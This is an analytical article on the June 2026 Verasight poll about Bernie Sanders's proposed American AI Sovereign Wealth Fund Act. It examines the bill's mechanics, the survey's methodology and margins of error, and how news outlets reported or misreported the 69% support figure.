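# Media and political reaction to the July 2026 poll on a public AI wealth fund

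## The bill and the order of events in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the American survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about a proposal to make artificial intelligence companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Half of the respondents saw a wording that credited the proposal only to "a Senator", and 69% of that half supported it. The business news channel CNBC reported the figure on Sunday 12 July. One reason it drew attention was its size. According to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, published the same day, an idea that had sounded radical a year earlier now had majority support. The job market was probably another reason. The Next Web noted that technology companies accounted for nearly a third of US layoffs in the first half of 2026 while raising their spending on AI.

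Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the proposal on 18 June as the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act.

### What a sovereign wealth fund is

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns for the benefit of its citizens. Governments usually fill one with surplus revenue to save for the long term and stabilize the economy (Schena, 2026). Norway built its fund from oil money, and it is now worth more than $2 trillion. Alaska created a similar but smaller fund, the Permanent Fund, fifty years ago. It holds over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, and sends residents a yearly check, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

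Sanders cites the Norway and Alaska funds as models, but those drew on resources that the government already owned, whereas the bill would take shares from private companies. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) relays this objection from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, journalism and computer code, mostly without permission or payment. That is a moral claim on the companies' wealth, and it would be much harder to defend in court than Norway's legal title to its oil.

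### The tax and the companies it would reach

The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a "one-time" tax of 50%, which companies would pay in stock instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of all its shares, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but the new ones would dilute their stakes. Someone who owned 10% of the company before the tax would own 5% after it. Those shareholders include pension funds and the managers of ordinary Americans' retirement accounts, so Axios, in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, asked whether the tax would take from the people it is meant to help.

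Although the tax is described as one-time, a company that later issued more stock, including stock given to employees as pay, would owe the fund a share of that too, so that the public's half would not slowly shrink. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its stock instead of 50%, and the bill has rules to stop companies from escaping the tax by moving their legal home abroad.

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Gross receipts are sales, not profits, so a company that loses money could still owe half its stock. The bill defines AI business broadly, covering AI data centers, the chips and other hardware in them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Axios pointed out that the tax would apply to Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well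 as OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude.

Several of these companies also have businesses outside AI. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, each company over the threshold would have to separate its AI business from its other businesses. The AI company could not then run any other kind of business, own a stake in one, lend to one, share a director with one or have a parent company in another trade. The public would get half of the AI company but no share of the other businesses. The tax would be due when the split was complete or when the 90 days ran out, whichever came first.

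It is doubtful that anyone could carry out such a split. Companies like Microsoft sell AI inside their other products, and Axios compared the task to separating "online" from "offline" business in 1998, shortly before that distinction lost most of its meaning. The bill defines which activities count as AI but barely addresses products that are partly AI, and 90 days is very little time to break up some of the largest companies in the world.

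### Who would control the shares

A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund. The President would appoint its seven commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own any stake in the AI companies they supervised or have worked for one in the previous two years.

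Sanders's office announced the bill in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and promised that the nominees would come from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill, however, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four of the seats and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. Each normally belongs to the party that controls their chamber, and Republicans controlled both chambers in June 2026. The minority party would have two protections. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and for five of the seats, whoever drew up the list would have to consult the senior minority member of a committee.

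The commission would vote all of the fund's shares and put as many representatives on each company's board as the shares allowed. The new shares would come in the same classes as the old ones, so at companies where the founders hold stock with extra votes, the fund would receive an equal amount of that stock. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it.

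The bill also directs the commission to use those votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's board representatives could pursue these goals even where they conflict with the company's financial interests, a freedom ordinary directors don't have. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and it could not use its stakes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete.

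### The $1,000 dividend

The check is the easiest part of the plan to explain to a voter. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% of that each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, which is the basis for the promise of "more than $1,000."

This calculation leaves little room for a lower valuation. At $6.8 trillion the payment would be exactly $1,000, and *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives Sanders's estimate in one place as "nearly" $7 trillion. If the companies lost half their value, the payment would be a little over $500. Sanders has said that the public cannot lose money even if AI turns out to be a bubble, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." He made that remark on a call with reporters, covered in *'Make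 AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026). He is right that the public would have no purchase price to lose, but the yearly payment would still rise and fall with the market.

The press release says only that the $7 trillion figure reflects "current valuations". Neither the release nor the bill summary lists the companies in the estimate or explains how Sanders's staff valued them. If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, all of it must be worth about $14 trillion. Anthropic, which Cappelletti reports was recently valued at $965 billion, would contribute about $480 billion, or 7% of the fund. Most of the fund would therefore have to come from other companies, and presumably much of it from the giants that already trade on the stock market. But for a company like Amazon or Microsoft, the fund would get half of the AI business only, and that business has no market price until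 the company splits. The estimate also assumes that investors would value these companies just as highly once a public commission held half the votes, which they might not.

A fund that holds shares can pay people only from dividends or by selling some of the shares. Munis noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most valuable AI companies, do not make a profit, and unprofitable companies seldom pay dividends. Axios reads the bill as forbidding the fund to sell and objects that it includes no other way to pay the 5%. The clause says only that no payout "shall require" a sale, which may allow a voluntary one, but the bill still has no plan for raising $350 billion a year. The commission's duties could make this harder, because directors who put worker welfare or safety ahead of earnings may leave less to distribute.

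The payment would not be automatic either. According to the bill summary, the fund "would pay out an annual dividend", but under the bill itself the 5%, less running costs, is only "authorized to be appropriated". In American budget law that phrase permits spending without providing the money, so Congress would have to pass further legislation before anyone received a check. The bill also allows Congress to spend some of the money on health care, education, housing or the environment, whereas the $1,000 figure assumes that all of it goes to direct payments.

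### From the essay to the Swedish report

Sanders first set out the plan in a New York Times essay on the morning of Monday 1 June. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) confirms the date. His campaign sent supporters the full text under the heading *AI was built on the collective knowledge of humanity*. The essay already included the 50% tax in stock, the voting shares and the eventual payments to the public. It also promised the government "an equal representation" on each company's board, a phrase that is not in the bill. Sanders acknowledged that a large government stake would be complicated, especially at companies for which AI is only part of the business, and left the details for later.

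The official record of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as S. 4825, introduced in the Senate on Thursday 18 June. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill's text, which set out how the fund would work, was released the same day.

Verasight also began its fieldwork on 18 June and finished the next day, according to its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Few respondents can have known what was in the bill. Some had perhaps heard about the essay, then two and a half weeks old, and a few may have seen the first news stories about the bill, but hardly anyone will have read its 38 pages of tax law. The question mentioned only the transfer of 50% of AI companies' stock to a publicly owned fund, so the 69% were supporting the general idea. It left out the break-up of companies like Amazon, the commission and its board seats, and the $1,000 check. Some of those details might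 have lowered support and the check might well have raised it, so it is hard to guess how a fuller question would have changed the result.

Verasight published the number before CNBC did, on 29 June, in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), an article mainly about AI regulation that mentioned the stock transfer only near the end. The number was public for almost two weeks before it became news. The article gives the fieldwork dates as 18 to 29 June, which is probably a mistake, since it came out on 29 June.

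Some of the fiercest criticism of the plan also dates from June. Eshtiaghi's article *Why Bernie Sanders's AI Bill Is Fascistic and Dangerous* was online at the libertarian site Mises Wire by 29 June. It came out well before CNBC's report and never mentions the poll, so it is a reaction to the bill rather than to the poll.

Coverage prompted by the poll began on 12 July with reports from CNBC, The Next Web and the trade publication Human Resources Director, which published Tilo (2026), *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. Sanders shared CNBC's report on X and cited the 69% as support for his bill, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. The technology site TechRadar followed on 13 July. On 14 July, the technology site Futurism published Landymore (2026), *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*, and InvestmentNews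 published *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). TechRadar published a second article late on 17 July, Cawley (2026), *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*.

The story reached Sweden on 21 July, when the business site Realtid published Stenlund (2026), *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier* ("Americans support proposal to seize AI shares"). Stenlund called the poll new, though Verasight had finished its fieldwork more than a month earlier.

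## The survey's questions, sample and margin of error

Only two of the 17 questions in Verasight's June survey were about the stock transfer, and they were versions of the same question. Most of the others were about which AI tools people use, what worries them about AI and how they would regulate it. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight's results page of 13 July, lists the firm itself as the survey's sponsor, so apparently no outside client with an interest in the bill paid for the stock transfer question.

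### Recruitment and weighting

Verasight draws its respondents from a panel of people who have agreed to take surveys. It recruits them by contacting randomly selected addresses, texting people at random and targeting people online. Members confirm their identity through a mobile phone registered with a major US carrier. They earn points for each survey, which they can exchange for cash, gift cards or donations to charity. For the June survey, Verasight invited members by email, then removed duplicates, suspected bots and anyone who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast.

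No panel matches the country exactly, so Verasight weighted the answers, counting those from underrepresented groups more heavily. For example, if people without a college degree were 50% of a sample but 60% of all adults, each of their answers would count 1.2 times. Verasight weighted its sample to match the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly household survey, on age, sex, race and ethnicity, income, education, region and whether people live in a metropolitan area. It also matched the balance between the parties in recent Pew Research Center surveys and the way Americans voted in 2024. Those political adjustments matter because a sample with too many Democrats would probably have overstated support for a left-wing senator's bill.

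People who join a survey panel for points may differ from others of the same age, education and party, and weighting on those traits won't correct the difference. Verasight calculates its margin of error with a formula for random samples, which suits its recruitment by address and text message better than its online targeting. The company warns that its surveys may contain error it has not measured.

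### The two versions of the question

The stock-transfer question was a split-sample experiment. Verasight randomly assigned 849 respondents to a version describing recent legislation from "a Senator" that would require AI companies to give half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". The other 841 saw the same wording, but with the proposal credited to Senator Bernie Sanders. Both groups then chose one of four answers.

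| Answer | Unnamed version (849 people) | Named version (841 people) | Difference, in points | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% | +3 | ±4.7 |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% | −8 | ±5.5 |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% | +1 | ±4.5 |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% | +3 | ±3.8 |
| All support | 69% | 64% | −5 | ±5.3 |

The four answers to the unnamed version add up to 101% because of rounding. Verasight did not publish the margins in the last column, but they can be calculated from the margin it gave for the whole survey.

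The 69% comes from 849 people, although The Next Web and others reported it for all 1,690 respondents. Averaging the two versions of the question gives about 66.5% for the whole sample. In the post that Webull quotes, Sanders cited the 69% as support for "my bill", but support was 64% among the respondents who were told the bill was his.

### The margin of error for half a sample

Verasight published a margin of error of ±2.8 points for questions that all 1,690 people answered. The standard formula for a random sample of that size, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives ±2.4 points. In the formula, n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a particular answer. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which produces the widest margin. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true figure in about 19 surveys out of 20.

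Verasight's margin of error is about 1.17 times that of a simple random sample of the same size, because it accounts for weighting. Weighting counts some answers more than others, which makes the result less precise, as if fewer people had been surveyed. Pollsters measure this loss of precision with the "design effect", which is the square of that ratio, or about 1.4 here.

For 849 people the formula gives ±3.4, and multiplying by 1.17 raises it to ±4. Multiplying the full sample's 2.8 by the square root of two gives the same result, since halving a sample increases its margin by that factor. Another pollster's figures from the same summer show a similar increase. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives a margin of ±3.48 points for its whole sample of 1,320 adults, and ±4.97 and ±4.88 for the two batches in which they were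 surveyed.

With a margin of error of ±4 percentage points, support was probably between 65% and 73% for the unnamed version and between 60% and 68% for the named one. Both ranges are well above half, so the sample size is not a reason to doubt the finding that most Americans said yes to this question.

The effect of Sanders's name is harder to pin down. A difference between two groups has a wider margin than either group's own figure, because chance can push one result up and the other down. The calculation combines the uncertainty of both:

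1.96 × 1.17 × √(0.69 × 0.31/849 + 0.64 × 0.36/841) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points.

The observed gap of 5 points is just within the margin of error. If the name had made no difference, a gap of 5 points or more would still have appeared in about one survey in sixteen. Ignoring the weighting would give a margin of 4.5 points and make the gap look statistically significant when it is not.

Rounding adds to the uncertainty. Verasight's full report puts the share who would let the government block a risky AI system at 81%, while its results page of 13 July puts it at 80%. If the 69% and 64% figures are rounded too, the actual gap in the sample could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points, and a 6-point gap would be outside the margin of error. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the experiment showed no effect. The best single estimate is that Sanders's name reduced support for the proposal by 5 points,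 but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 10 points. The technology site Gizmodo called it a "slight dip", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

Strong support was 3 points higher in the version that named Sanders, but the margin of error on that difference is ±4.7 points, so the increase could easily be chance.

The 8-point fall in people who "somewhat" supported the proposal is the only difference in the table that exceeds its margin of error. Comparing four answers makes it more likely that one will exceed its margin by chance, so the result is suggestive at most. If the fall is real, the name mainly affected people with mild views. Some may have become firm supporters and others opponents, which would leave total support only slightly lower.

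The experiment may also understate the effect of Sanders's name, because some of the people who read about "a Senator" had probably already heard of his plan and knew which senator it was.

### Age and party

Support for the unnamed version fell with age, from 81% among people aged 18 to 29 to 69% at 30 to 49, 66% at 50 to 64 and 62% at 65 and over. Strong opposition rose from 4% in the youngest group to 17% in the oldest.

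The 81% support among the youngest respondents is uncertain. In the version that named Sanders, their support was 69%, the same as among people aged 30 to 49. It would be odd if his name had put off young people the most, since they were among his keenest supporters in two presidential campaigns. If people under 30 made up a fifth of each half of the sample, each half had about 170 of them, and the margin of error on any figure for them is around ±9 points. Some of the 12-point fall is probably due to chance. The oldest group was less favorable than the youngest in both versions, though, so the general pattern is more believable than the exact numbers.

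Verasight's full report breaks down the results only by age. The party figures are in the article Verasight published on 29 June. Support for the unnamed version was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. Republican support for the named version was 48%. Verasight says that support was fairly even across levels of education and income.

These party figures are hard to reconcile with the overall 69%, which has to be an average of the groups' results, weighted by group size. The age results do average 69% if the sample had roughly the age mix of American adults. But 82%, 77% and 59% can average 69% only if Republicans were more than half of the sample, and weighting by party and past vote should have prevented that. Perhaps the article leaves out people who gave no party, and their support was unusually low. Otherwise at least one of the numbers is wrong. The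 article also gives the wrong dates for the fieldwork, so a second error would not be surprising.

Among Republicans, 59% supported the idea when they did not see who was behind it, and 48% did when they saw the name. If these figures are right, they suggest that the name mattered more to Republicans than to everyone else, but it is unclear whether most Republicans support the idea. Whether the 11-point fall is more than chance depends on how many Republicans were surveyed, which Verasight does not say. If there were 280 in each half of the sample, about a third of the respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be just under 10 points and the fall would exceed it. If there were fewer than about 215 in each half, the fall would be within the margin.

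### No "not sure", and no case against

Respondents could say that they strongly or somewhat supported or opposed the proposal, but not that they were unsure. Many probably were unsure, since the question described a bill that was at most a day old.

Three other questions in the same survey did include an option for people who were unsure or didn't know enough to answer, and many chose it. Asked whether AI companies propose regulations to protect the public or to benefit themselves, 33% said they were unsure or lacked the information to say. Another 35% were not sure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a model, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

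As a rough illustration, suppose that a third of supporters and a third of opponents in the unnamed version would have chosen "not sure" if they could. Support would drop from 69% to 46% and opposition from about 31% to 21%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than two to one, but they would no longer be a majority. The extra option might have drawn more heavily from supporters, because people who answer "somewhat" are the most likely to have weak opinions, and 48% of respondents somewhat supported the proposal while 20% somewhat opposed it.

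Verasight also gave no argument against the proposal and mentioned no cost. It used the accurate words "require" and "transfer" and avoided crudely loaded ones such as "seize" and "fair share". But it told respondents that the American public would own the fund, which meant they would own part of it, and did not say who would lose anything. A respondent who thought only of OpenAI's founders would have understood the question rather differently from one who thought of their own pension fund's shares in Microsoft.

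A poll from the week before gives some idea of how opposing arguments can affect people's answers. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors stronger AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Several questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) present what supporters and critics say, then offer "not sure" as an answer. In that poll, 65% favored a formal government safety review for advanced AI models, 19% opposed it and 15% were not sure. In Verasight's survey, which gave no arguments and no "not sure" option, 89% supported review of the most powerful systems by independent evaluators.

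The "not sure" option alone can explain about half of that 24-point difference. Of the AIPI respondents who took a side, 77% were in favor, so excluding the undecided narrows the gap to 12 points. The rest could come from the arguments, from AIPI asking about a government review and Verasight about an independent one, or from the difference between likely voters and all adults.

AIPI's poll also contains statements with no counterargument, and these drew much more support than its two-sided questions. Of those polled, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that Congress should deal with the risk of losing control of AI. Where AIPI described both sides of a policy, support ranged from 55%, for working with other countries on shared safety standards, to 70%, for cybersecurity requirements. An off switch may simply be more popular than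 an international agreement, but the gap is also consistent with objections making people more hesitant.

Hearing objections does not always reduce support for a policy by much. Researchers at the University of Maryland showed people arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make decisions, and 79% still favored requiring those programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. But a compulsory transfer of stock is less familiar than a safety test, which almost everybody understands, and people may not think of the objections to it unless somebody raises them.

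### What respondents had just been asked

Earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers. If Verasight's report lists the questions in the order they were asked, respondents reached the stock transfer question near the end, after a long series about what AI might do. They had already said how worried they were about AI helping to make biological weapons, attacking power grids, escaping human control and causing job losses, with 87% at least somewhat concerned about job losses. They had also answered a question about whether AI companies propose regulations out of self-interest. The questions immediately before the stock transfer were about respondents' own finances, including whether AI companies had made those better or worse.

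The earlier questions also covered possible benefits of AI, including how excited people were about its use in medicine, scientific research and education, and 61% were at least somewhat excited about research. On personal finances, 63% said AI companies had made no difference, 25% felt worse off because of them and 12% felt better off. Answering questions about job losses and household budgets first may still have made respondents more receptive to a plan to share the industry's wealth. The size of any such effect is unknown because Verasight did not ask any respondents about the stock transfer first. Both versions of the question came at the same point in the survey, so the order cannot explain the gap between them, but it could have raised or lowered support in both.

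Hostility to AI companies cannot fully explain the 69% support for the stock transfer. In the survey's final question, 37% said that AI companies do more harm than good, 27% said they do more good than harm, and the rest said they do about equal amounts of both. Even if everyone in the first group had supported the transfer, they would make up only a little over half of its supporters. A large share of supporters must therefore have thought that AI companies do at least as much good as harm.

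### Other polls on sharing AI wealth

Verasight asked about a related idea in another survey and found much lower support. It gave 1,000 adults a list of seven things policymakers might do about AI and told them to check every one they would ask for. A tax on AI companies and data centers to pay a dividend to all Americans came first, with 39.9%, followed by free retraining with 37.3% and easier access to unemployment benefits with 36.3%. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing, and 17.7% wanted to ban AI. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) came out on 13 July, the day after CNBC's report on the stock transfer, but the fieldwork took place from 3 to 8 June, so the lower figure does not mean that support fell between June and July.

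People who left the box empty may have disliked the idea, had no view or just cared more about something else on the list, so the 39.9% figure does not mean that about 60% were opposed. The polling group Data for Progress asked voters about similar policies one at a time, and 74% supported a tax on AI companies to pay for job training, twice the share who had checked retraining on Verasight's list. Support was 70% for using such a tax to expand unemployment insurance and 59% for using it to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

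The question format seems to have changed the ranking of the uses as well as the level of support. Payments to everyone were the most popular choice on Verasight's list but the least popular of the four uses that Data for Progress reported. This may be partly because "universal basic income" is a familiar political label with committed opponents, while "AI dividend" is new and sounds like something an investor is owed.

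CNBC made famous the finding that 69% of Americans supported public ownership of half the AI industry, but the CNBC All-America poll found much less support for government ownership in the same month. It asked voters whether it is appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies. Opinion Today (2026), a newsletter about polling, reported on 21 July that 19% said it is, 49% said it is not and 32% were undecided.

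The CNBC and Verasight results can both be true because the questions differed. CNBC asked about companies in general, at a time when the Trump administration was taking stakes in several of them, and allowed people to be undecided. Its question also made the federal government the owner, whereas Verasight's said "the American public". Under the bill those would be much the same, since a commission inside the Treasury would hold the shares, but people are likely to think of bureaucrats when asked about the government and of themselves when asked about the public.

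In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) reported that 23% of registered voters thought it appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company, while 56% disapproved. In the same poll, however, 43% favored the government's new stake in the chipmaker Intel and 38% opposed it. Many voters who disliked such stakes in general evidently made an exception for Intel, and they may do the same for AI companies. But voters also wanted the government to sell the Intel shares as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%, which is a poor sign for a fund meant to last.

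The Annenberg survey ran from 16 June to 19 July, overlapping with Verasight's, but had no question about public ownership, an AI tax or a dividend. On its closest question, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Those numbers happen to be close to Verasight's on the stock transfer. Annenberg's panel was recruited entirely at random, so its results make it more plausible that many Republicans want the government to do something about AI, but they do not show that Republicans want it to own half the industry.

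A much larger survey did include a public fund and did give both sides. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, published on 28 August 2026 by CSAIP, an organization that develops economic policies for AI, describes the survey, which CSAIP conducted with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. They tested 79 policies, including the creation of a US sovereign wealth fund. Respondents read one very short argument for each policy and one against it, then had to choose a side. CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed.

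After respondents had heard the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. Net support was at least 15 points for 48 of them and at least 40 for the top 12. But policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxation, income support or ownership. CSAIP also describes taxation and ownership as the least familiar ways of responding to AI's effects on the economy. Before respondents had heard any objections, Verasight's unnamed version had net support of about 37 points, which would have been too low for CSAIP's top 12, and its named version had 28.

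This is the closest to a fair test of the idea of a sovereign wealth fund, but it doesn't measure support for the bill, because a country can create such a fund without taking half of anyone's stock, as Norway did. CSAIP also gave respondents no undecided option, so its results, like Verasight's, include people who picked a side only because they had to.

In September, a Center for Strategic Politics poll went further than Sanders and asked about public ownership and operation of whole industries, though only among Democratic voters. People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, presented the results on 30 October in *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). Large majorities supported public ownership of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railroads. For AI, the article says that "far more" voters were in favor than opposed. It would presumably have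 mentioned a majority, as it did for railroads, so support was probably below half, with many people undecided. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026), which appears to discuss the same poll, calls the support for AI "significant". Verasight found 82% support among Democrats, but its question was about half of the companies' stock and didn't include a "don't know" option.

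## How English-language news outlets reported the figure

CNBC reported the 69% figure as a story about jobs. The URL of its report, which Landymore linked to in Futurism, includes the words "majority of us workers support ai fund amid tech layoffs". Verasight had published the same figure on 29 June in an article about AI regulation that didn't mention layoffs. The jobs angle probably helped the figure get news coverage, since far more people follow the job market than safety testing.

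Verasight's chief executive, Benjamin Leff, told CNBC that the public saw AI sovereign funds as "a tool to distribute the gains from the AI industry". Landymore ran the remark beneath the headline. The Next Web paraphrased it and added, "That framing is doing a lot of work." The comment was fair because Verasight had not asked respondents what such a fund was for, and neither version of its question used the word "sovereign".

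### Layoffs as an explanation

Several outlets that followed CNBC also focused on jobs. The Next Web described public ownership as an idea that "was fringe until the layoffs started". It cited Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, who estimates that around 15 million workers, or more than 9% of the labor force, could lose their jobs during a ten-year transition to AI. TechRadar's *‘The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors’*, published the next day, repeated the estimate and added that the tech sector had laid off more than 166,000 people so far in 2026. TechRadar contrasted these losses with the $27 trillion in market value that, according to Goldman Sachs, AI companies have gained since late 2022.

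The layoffs that had already happened were far smaller than the forecast. If 15 million workers are about 9% of the labor force, the labor force is about 167 million people, and 166,000 layoffs are 0.1% of it. Very few of Verasight's respondents can have lost a tech job that year. If layoffs raised support for the stock transfer, they must have done so mainly by worrying people who still had jobs or by making the companies look greedy.

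Verasight's survey provides limited evidence for this. It found that 72% of respondents agreed that AI will lead to fewer job opportunities. But when Verasight asked how much anxiety people felt about AI in six areas of life, employment and job security came last, with 49% feeling some or a great deal of anxiety, compared with 67% for the authenticity of information and 66% for privacy.

People under 30 were the most anxious about work, at 59% compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over, and they were also the most supportive of the stock transfer. But 62% of the oldest group supported the unnamed version, and most Americans of that age have retired, so they had little reason to worry about their own jobs, though they may have worried about their children's. Verasight did not report whether the people most anxious about work were also the most likely to support the transfer, which would be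 a more direct test.

### The reports beside the questionnaire

Verasight asked about a bill that would "require" AI companies to give half their stock to a publicly owned fund. The table compares the unnamed version of that question with later reports. Tilo's article appeared in Human Resources Director and Landymore's in Futurism.

| Source | Who gave the 69% | Number of people | Word for the compulsion | Suggestion of change |
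|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight's question | US adults | 849 | "require" | None |
| The Next Web, 12 July | Americans | 1,690 | "forcing" | "radical a year ago" |
| Tilo, 12 July | Americans, "employees" | 1,690 | None | "corporate trust collapses" |
| TechRadar, 13 July | Americans, "US citizens" | 1,690 | "forced" | "surge in support" |
| Landymore, 14 July | "US employees" | 1,700 | "forcing", "seizing" | "now support" |
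| InvestmentNews, 14 July | Americans | Not given | "requiring" | "support grows" |

None of these outlets reported that only half of the sample had answered the question behind the 69%. The mistake was easy to make, because Verasight's article of 29 June says that the firm split its respondents at random but gives only the total of 1,690. The full survey report gives the size of each half beside the question, and Tilo linked directly to that spot. The mistake made the poll look somewhat more precise than it was, with a margin of error of ±2.8 points instead of ±4, but it did little harm because support was far above half with either margin.

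Calling the respondents "employees" was a plainer error. Verasight surveyed adults, including students, retired people and others without jobs, and published no separate result for people in work. Support among workers may not be very different. If the sample had roughly the age mix of American adults, leaving out everyone aged 65 and over would raise support for the unnamed version from 69% to about 71%. But readers who learn that 69% of employees want half of the AI industry's stock will probably assume the motive is fear of being replaced, which Verasight's results don't establish.

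Tilo used both descriptions, referring to "employees" and "workers" in the opening sentence and to American adults further down. Human Resources Director's readers manage employees, which may explain the choice. Landymore used both in a single sentence, citing a survey of 1,700 adults for the views of US employees. A reader would have had to open the survey to tell which description was right.

The word "forcing" describes the policy accurately, since the bill would require companies to hand over stock and penalize those that underpay. But respondents never saw the word, and some people who would "require" a company to do something might hesitate to "force" it. The headlines therefore made the public sound more combative than its answers were.

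The word "seizing" in Landymore's headline is further from both the poll question and the bill, which would dilute shareholders' stakes instead of taking their shares. The difference might matter little to a shareholder whose stake fell by half, but "seize" suggests officials taking property from its owners, whereas Verasight's respondents had agreed to a "transfer".

TechRadar reported in its headline that 69% of Americans wanted half of AI stock in a "state-owned investment fund", but the poll had told respondents that the American public would own the fund. The two descriptions amount to the same thing under the bill. The change may still matter, because Americans have been much less supportive of government ownership when pollsters have used that term. "Want" is also a strong word for a result in which 48% supported the proposal only somewhat.

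### Support with Sanders's name attached

Tilo, TechRadar and InvestmentNews reported 64% support in the version of the question that named Sanders. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* also reported this figure, kept the word "require" and quoted that version in full. The Next Web left out the 64%. The omission matters because The Next Web introduced the stock transfer as the central policy of Sanders's bill, and 64% is the level of support among people who knew the policy was his.

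The outlets that gave the lower figure drew rather large conclusions from it. Tilo wrote that support "barely wavered". InvestmentNews thought the result suggested "broad appeal beyond a single political figure", which is reasonable, since the proposal had majority support under both descriptions. TechRadar went further and took the small dip as a sign of a "bi-partisan desire" to redistribute AI wealth. That doesn't follow, because a total of 64% doesn't show how support split between the parties. If Democrats and independents were two thirds of a sample and 80% of them said yes, the total would reach 64% with only 32% of Republicans in favor.

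Verasight had already published the figures for Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48% when the question named Sanders. TechRadar and InvestmentNews reported neither number.

InvestmentNews also reported that respondents were told the proposal came from a "divisive Democratic Senator". Sanders is an independent, and Verasight's question gave only his name and office. If it had described him as a Democrat, Republicans might have answered differently.

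### Trust in AI companies

Human Resources Director paired the stock transfer with a second finding, that "corporate trust collapses". Verasight's survey did find plenty of distrust. Asked about the regulations that AI companies propose, 43% said they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. But Verasight gave no earlier figures for comparison, so the survey doesn't show that trust fell.

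Tilo also reported that 30% of respondents trusted the government's judgment on the safety of AI models more than that of "prominent AI developers". Verasight's question named one developer, Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the government over a new model. Anthropic was chosen by 14%, and Tilo did not mention the 56% who had no opinion. The article also reported that 49% wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, but not that 35% were unsure. Both omissions make respondents seem more certain than they were.

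Tilo and TechRadar both wrote that 89% of respondents wanted companies to disclose the results of "all internal safety testing", and InvestmentNews also referred to "internal" testing. Verasight had asked about the results of safety testing for companies' "most powerful AI systems", and its question didn't include the words "all" or "internal". Three writers are unlikely to have added "internal" independently, so they probably took it from a common source, perhaps the press release about the poll that Landymore linked to. The release's web address includes the phrase "staggering public support", so some of the excitement in the coverage may have started there.

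The difference matters because a rule covering all internal tests would apply to every minor product and abandoned experiment, whereas Verasight's respondents supported disclosure only for the strongest systems.

### The objections that readers saw

The Next Web devoted a section to the case against the plan. It reported that critics regard the transfer as a taking of private property and expect it to discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. The bill has rules against companies moving their legal home to avoid the tax, but those would not stop an entrepreneur from founding a new company in another country.

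The Next Web also pointed out that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that an AI "jobs apocalypse" is unlikely. If he is right, a policy designed for mass unemployment would be solving the wrong problem. This objection is stronger against the news coverage than against the bill, because Sanders also argues that the companies built their products from other people's work, and that argument doesn't depend on job losses.

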